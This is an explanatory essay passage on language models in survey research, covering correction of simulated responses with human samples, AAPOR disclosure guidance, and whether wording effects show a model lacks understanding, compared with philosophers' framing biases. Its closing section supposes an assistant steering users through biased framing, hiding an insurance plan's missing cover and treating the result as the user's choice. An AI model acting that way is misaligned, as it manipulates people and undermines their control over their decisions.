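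If the expert in the checklist study had looked only at GPT-4's flags, she could have rejected the ones she thought wrong, but she would have missed most of the problems she found by reading the questions herself. It is safer for the expert to review the whole draft before reading the model's comments, because seeing them first could draw her attention away from problems the model missed. The comments are still useful, since some of GPT-4's flags may have identified real problems that she had overlooked.

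Human review is even less reliable for simulated answers than for questions. An expert can often see that a question is double-barrelled, but can't tell from a plausible set of percentages that they are 12 points out. Checking them requires asking people. Ting Yan, a survey methodologist, makes the general point that a human in the loop is "necessary but not sufficient" in the slides for a conference talk, *Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection* (2026).

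### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

A fairly small number of real respondents can be enough to correct a simulated survey. A researcher can simulate a large sample, ask a random sample of the population the same question, and compare each person's answer with their simulated counterpart's. The average difference estimates the model's error, which the researcher then subtracts from the result of the large simulated sample. Broska and colleagues proposed this method for language models in 2025, calling it a "mixed subjects design". It uses prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many predictions with a few real observations.

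For an average or a percentage, the formula is

corrected estimate = *F* − (*f* − *y*)

Here *F* is the average simulated answer in the large sample, *f* is the average simulated answer for the people in the human sample, and *y* is those people's average real answer. The term in brackets is the estimated error.

In an invented example, a model simulates 10,000 residents of a town, and 60% of them support a new tram line. The researcher also interviews 400 other residents, chosen at random, and simulates the same 400:

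| | Simulated yes | Simulated no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real yes | 134 | 50 | 184 |
| Real no | 98 | 118 | 216 |
| Total | 232 | 168 | 400 |

In this group, 58% of the simulated answers and 46% of the real ones are "yes", so the model overstates "yes" answers by an estimated 12 points. The corrected estimate is 60% − 12% = 48%. Without the correction, the researcher would have reported 60% with a margin of error of about 1 point, a range that probably excludes the true figure.

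But the correction has its own sampling error, because it comes from only 400 people. If *N* is the size of the large simulated sample and *n* the size of the human one, the standard error is

√(Var(simulated)/*N* + Var(real − simulated)/*n*)

In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. The 400 interviews alone would have given 46% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding 10,000 simulated answers made the result less precise. This happened because the model predicts individuals poorly. The real and simulated answers in the table have a correlation of 0.28, the same as Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When real and simulated answers vary by similar amounts, the simple correction gives a more precise estimate than the human sample alone only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

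A refined version gives the simulation less weight when it is less informative:

corrected estimate = *y* + *w*(*F* − *f*)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the formula above, and setting *w* = 0 leaves out the simulation. The best weight in the example is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 46.5% with a standard error of 2.4 points. At that weight, the 10,000 simulated answers improve precision as much as about 30 additional interviews would. That number would rise to about 90 if the correlation were 0.44, roughly the most that Suchecki and Florès thought the facts in their personas would allow, and to about 350 if it were 0.7. A cheap simulation could therefore be good value if it predicted individuals well.

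The method fails if the people interviewed do not represent the population in the large simulated sample. Suppose a quarter of the population is over 65, and the model overstates support by 20 points in that group but is accurate for everyone else. If the researcher interviews only younger people, the estimated error will be zero, so the correction will change nothing and the final figure will be 5 points too high. Tuning the model on the answers later used to measure its error would also make it look more accurate than it is.

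People also have to answer the same question as the simulated respondents, at about the same time. Pew's simulation put approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April 2026. Subtracting January's 9-point error from April's figure would have given 37%, but real approval had fallen to 34%. Using the error from a different question would be even riskier, because the model was nearly right on some of Pew's questions and far off on others.

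Even a perfect correction would only reproduce how people answer that question as worded. If the wording is leading, it biases the human sample's answers too, and the correction moves the estimate towards the biased result. To detect the bias, the researcher would have to ask people both versions of the question and correct the estimate for each version separately. This is a small split-ballot experiment, and the simulation can at best make the comparison somewhat more precise.

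### Professional guidance

Safeguards are of little use to readers who cannot tell whether a researcher applied them. Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues report that several speakers at the May 2025 conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) described their prompting methods as proprietary. They propose that anyone who publishes survey results involving a language model should disclose:

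- what the model did, including whether it wrote or evaluated questions, talked to respondents or produced simulated answers;
- the model's name, its version and the date of use;
- sample prompts, the prompting method, and who checked or edited the output;
- how the researchers validated the results, with comparisons for subgroups as well as overall distributions where these apply.

They add that sharing failed prompts may be as useful as sharing those that worked. This would help readers judge whether a result was typical or the best of many attempts. The date matters because a company can change a model without changing its name.

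Rothschild and colleagues see high potential and manageable risk in using models to design survey questions, but limited benefit and high risk in using them as respondents. They say simulated answers are not currently a reliable substitute for human ones, even for groups that surveys fail to reach. They therefore consider disclosure most important when a study includes simulated respondents.

The same paper called for a task force, ideally under AAPOR, to develop shared standards. AAPOR set one up and in May 2026 published its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues. The task force also developed a disclosure tool. AAPOR (2026) described the task force as a response to the rapid spread of generative AI through every stage of survey work, from questionnaire design to reporting. AAPOR's executive council reviews and accepts such reports,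 but AAPOR notes that the opinions in them are the writers' own and may not reflect the council's views.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* binds the association's members, who amended it in June 2026. Its stated goals include sound and ethical research and the "informed and appropriate use of research results". A pollster who published the 60% figure for the tram line without mentioning that none of the answers came from residents would have trouble meeting the second goal.

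## What susceptibility to wording does and does not show

Safeguards can make a model more useful without settling whether it understands neutral wording. One reason to doubt that it does is that rewording a question so often changes its answers. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Changes of wording that should not matter change models' answers.
2. Such changes would not affect the answers of anyone who understood neutral wording.
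3. Therefore, models do not understand neutral wording.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. "Understanding" has to mean something other than giving steady answers, or the argument would be circular. It could reasonably mean the other three abilities: explaining the rules, spotting a breach and writing a question that follows them. In the argument, a model's own answers then serve as a test of those abilities.

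### How far wording sways models

Wording sways many models, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions with known answers, using 12 versions of the instructions. On one multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers scored the probabilities of the listed options. When they had another model compare Gemma 2's written answers with the key instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The researchers conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring.

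This is only partly reassuring for survey researchers. People also graded answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. On 73% of the questions, the model answered all 12 versions correctly or all 12 incorrectly. On the other 27%, it was right with some versions of the instructions and wrong with others. Average accuracy can still stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Opinion questions also have no right answer to keep a model's responses consistent.

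Wording can affect a model without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test in which a model called Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. In one version of the task, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 trials, whether the wording presented the outcomes as gains or as losses. But its average confidence was 32% to 43% with one framing and 57% to 60% with the other, an effect that a study counting only choices would have missed.

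Some shifts in response to wording are reasonable. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.2 analysed the same medical evidence under two framings, one that fitted prior beliefs about what is harmful (such as alcohol) and one that went against them. Its conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between the two framings. Increasingly clear guidance on the right analysis reduced the gap to 72 and then 54 points. However, an analyst who already has good reason to think alcohol is harmful may reasonably read ambiguous data in that light, so part of the gap could reflect sound reasoning. Only shifts caused by words that carry no relevant information support the argument.

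A shift in answers also isn't enough to identify its cause, as Kang points out for question-order effects. Still, the evidence is strong enough to accept that irrelevant wording sways many models on many questions. It is harder to tell whether understanding would prevent this.

### Philosophers who know about framing

Professional philosophers are a good group to test because they spend years examining arguments and hypothetical cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups about equally. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

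A larger study tested expertise under more favourable conditions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them, while programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version described the same programmes by the number of people who would die. Each respondent read the disease scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, with different numbers, in random order. One scenario used the "saved" wording and the other used the "die" wording.

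The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first such scenario they saw:

| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The philosophers shifted slightly more than the other academics, but the difference was not significant. Half of the respondents were told to reflect on each case, including on different ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the others, but the wording affected them just as much. Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about framing effects and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but that knowledge did not protect them either. These philosophers are the closest human parallel to a model that can explain a wording effect and still show it.

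Order effects were just as persistent. Respondents rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: switching it to a track where it would kill one person, or pushing a hiker in front of it. When the switch came first, 24% gave both actions the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. Some respondents saw a trapdoor in place of the push. With both variants combined, 26% of philosophy professors who specialised in ethics rated the two actions equally when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that specialising in ethics reduced the order effect.

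These results show that a shift in someone's choice can be weak evidence about their expertise. If the "die" wording moves people only towards the gamble, it changes the choice of 47% of philosophers and 40% of other academics. For a person with an even chance of being a philosopher, learning that the wording had changed their choice would raise that chance only to 47/(47 + 40), or 54%. A shift would be much more informative if expertise strongly protected people against the effect of wording. If wording swayed 10% of the people who understood it and 50% of those who did not, a shift would reduce an even chance of understanding to 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%.

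Later evidence is slightly more favorable to experts. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing significantly affected both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In one case, describing an act in terms of the people it would save or the person it would kill significantly affected only laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a genuine advantage for the experts. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ, and Wiegmann later accepted that correcting for the number of tests would make this result non-significant.

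Experts other than philosophers show the pattern too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Valerie Reyna and others in which intelligence analysts were more prone to the disease framing effect than students. The dispute about expertise continues, and Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard methods of ethics against such findings. A defender who accepts the data has to say that people can be experts even though their answers to a questionnaire shift, which contradicts the argument about models.

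None of these studies tested survey methodologists, who might do better on ordinary survey questions than philosophers do on questions about disasters. It would be a little surprising, though, if knowing about leading questions protected methodologists when knowing about framing did not protect philosophers. A methodologist who shows order effects when answering questions may still write good ones. Respondents usually see one version of a question and answer it within seconds, whereas a designer can compare two versions, check them against a list of faults and test them on people.

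### Excuses that models may lack

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers should make the same distinction for language models, and list three things that can hide a model's competence:

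- The task demands something unrelated to the ability. When researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, the models often did worse than when researchers compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".
- The model has too little computation available before it answers. Letting it write out intermediate steps can turn failure into success.
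- Another process interferes. Networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition still made errors because memorised answers got in the way.

Interference might explain why a model can recognize leading wording when reviewing a question but still be swayed by it when answering. The model may have learned that "don't you agree" is a leading phrase, while the phrase still makes "yes" a more likely continuation. This is a conjecture, and without evidence of the interfering process, it could be used to excuse any failure. A good test is to remove the suspected source of interference and see whether the answers become steadier.

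People may also expect too much of models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Requiring a model to resist framing before crediting it with understanding would be an example, since many philosophers would fail that test too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that success on a single test does not establish an ability either.

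The comparison with people has weaknesses, however. Researchers often explain wording effects in people by fatigue, a wish to save effort or a wish to please the interviewer, all of which can shift the answers of someone who understands the question. A model does not get tired halfway through a questionnaire, and it has no interviewer to please. If these explanations do not apply, a shift in a model's answers is more likely to reflect how it handles the question itself.

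Experiments on shopping agents partly support this reply. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models, including GPT-5, choose between pairs of products in an online shop. They varied details such as the order of the products and whether the page included a line like "This product is a best seller!" In a comparison group of 30 people, viewing order changed the chance of choosing a product by 4 percentage points and the added lines by 9.9. Among the models, the effects of order, price, ratings and added lines reached more than 90 points. The researchers conclude that the models are strongly biased even without the mental limits that shape human biases.

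Not all of these effects are biases. Price and ratings are good reasons to choose a product, and "best seller" may be weak evidence of quality. The buyers in the main experiment had stated no preferences, so a model had to decide what mattered. The effect of viewing order is a bias, because the order gives no information about a product.

Models' reactions to typing errors do more to weaken the comparison with people. They suggest that a model's answers depend partly on the surface form of the text, which is different from sharing a human bias. This sensitivity may not extend to a model's reviews of survey questions. Researchers could check by asking a model to review the same slanted question with and without misspellings. If its judgment of the slant changed, the sensitivity would also affect the ability that matters for questionnaire design.

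The reply is also weaker than it seems. Fatigue and haste do not explain the philosophers' shifts well, because requiring them to reflect made no difference. Although a model has no wish to please in the human sense, chat training favours answers that people like, which could have a similar effect.

A more serious difficulty concerns the evidence that a model understands a concept at all. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus with the same mistake. A correct definition therefore rules out most human misunderstandings, but it is good evidence of a model's understanding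 only if models misunderstand concepts as people do.

To find out whether they do, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They did considerably better than chance at recognising examples. The published failure rate of 0.55 is on a scale where guessing scores 1, so about 27% of their answers were wrong.

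People readily overlook order effects in a methodologist's own answers because her textbook knowledge is good evidence that she can design a questionnaire. A model's textbook knowledge is much weaker evidence of that ability. So although the philosophers' results show that a model's shifting answers do not rule out understanding, they give no reason to think that the model understands. Evidence of understanding has to come from the questions the model writes and the faults it finds.

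### Models that hold steady

Giving the same answers when questions are reworded does not show that a model understands them, since a model that always chose "no opinion" would do the same. Tjuatja and colleagues note that resistance to wording can also make a model a poor stand-in for people.

A model whose answers barely change with wording could still be a good drafter, because drafting depends on knowing how other people will react. Someone who is certain that bus fares should fall will say yes to almost any version of a question about lower fares, but can still recognise that "Don't you agree that fares are too high?" would influence their neighbours. The model would have to get this knowledge from research on people, since its own answers would not shift enough to reveal the slant. Conversely, a model whose answers shifted just as people's do could help a researcher detect a slanted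 question, even if it could not explain what was wrong with it.

### Neutral in more than one sense

The argument also treats neutral wording as a single thing that a model either understands or does not. Designers try to avoid pushing respondents by keeping a question balanced, short and familiar, but these aims can conflict. Suppose that a town plans to charge people for driving into the centre, and that most residents know the plan by its opponents' name, "the driving tax". The council could ask:

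- "Do you support the central zone access fee?"
- "Do you support or oppose the driving tax?"
- "Some people say that charging drivers would clean the air, and others say that it would hurt shops. Do you support or oppose the charge?"

A reviewer could reasonably object to all three versions. The one with the official name is short and avoids the opponents' language, but it mentions only support, and some residents will not know what the fee is. The one that says "the driving tax" uses a name residents will recognise, but that name favours one side. The longest version gives an argument for each side, but it may introduce those arguments to people who had not considered either, and someone had to choose which arguments to include.

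Even deciding whether two wordings ask the same thing can be difficult. In the disease scenario, "saved" and "die" are both accurate. But the psychologist David Mandel argues that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and read the number of deaths in the same way. On that reading, the two versions describe different prospects, so it could be rational to choose safety in one and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would presumably know the numbers were exact, so their answers should have shifted less, but they did not. Mandel's reading also predicts the same pattern in the second scenario people saw, but their answers there moved towards those usual for the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that the shifts might be rational for some other reason.

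A similar dispute followed Horvath and Wiegmann's study. A reader suggested that describing an act as a killing makes people think of an intention to kill, which usually matters morally. Wiegmann agreed that the reaction probably tracks something relevant in general, even if it misleads people in this case. A researcher who calls a shift a wording effect has to judge that the difference in wording should not matter, and well-informed people can disagree about that. They also disagree about which flaws are worth fixing, as the three experts did when applying the same checklist to the same draft questions.

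Some questions are leading by any reasonable standard, such as "Don't you agree that this terrible tax should go?", and a model that missed this would have failed a fair test. For less obvious cases, researchers should specify which sense of neutrality they are testing, because a model might be good at balance, which is visible in the text, but bad at identifying which words sound normal to respondents.

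### One model in every role

A researcher could ask the same model to write a question, review it and simulate the answers, but the three stages may share the same errors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 draft questions are slanted, and that the model's review catches 70% of them and its simulated respondents reveal 60%. If the misses are unrelated, 200 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24 slanted questions get past both checks. If the simulation also misses every question that the review missed, 60 get through. Testing the two checks separately would not distinguish these cases, because each check has the same success rate in both.

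The problem is worse when a model reviews its own drafts. If it avoids the faults it can detect while writing, most of the faults that remain will be ones it can't detect. It may therefore catch a larger share of the faults that researchers plant than of the faults in its own drafts. For example, it might use a technical word, find nothing wrong with it on review, and then simulate respondents who all understand it, much as the simulated residents of Baltimore knew too much about their city.

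There is little evidence on how much these errors overlap. In the political trust experiment, GPT-4o filled all three roles, and some of its revised statements were still double-barrelled. But Mancoridis and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, failed to follow it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme. A model can catch some of its own mistakes, though a failed rhyme is easier to identify than a slanted question.

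Using a second company's model for the review helps only if it misses different faults from the first. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on one test, the results hardly changed. This was reassuring because the judges had an answer key and human graders largely agreed with the scoring. Neutrality has no answer key, and two models trained on similar texts could agree because they make the same mistake. An independent human review or a small pilot with real respondents would give the researcher a check that does not depend on the models.

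The same risk arises outside surveys when an AI system words the options it asks users to choose between. An assistant might say that one insurance plan saves £200 a year without mentioning the cover it lacks, then treat the answer as the user's own choice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their decisions, deducts 4 points for subtle steering, such as biased framing or leading statements, and 8 for making the decision or strongly pushing one option. But graders can penalise only the steering they notice, and they could easily overlook a choice between the words "saved" and "die". Warning users may not help much either, since the philosophers who knew about framing were still susceptible to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented may work better than training people to resist bias. For an assistant,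 that could mean listing the gains and losses of every option in the same form.
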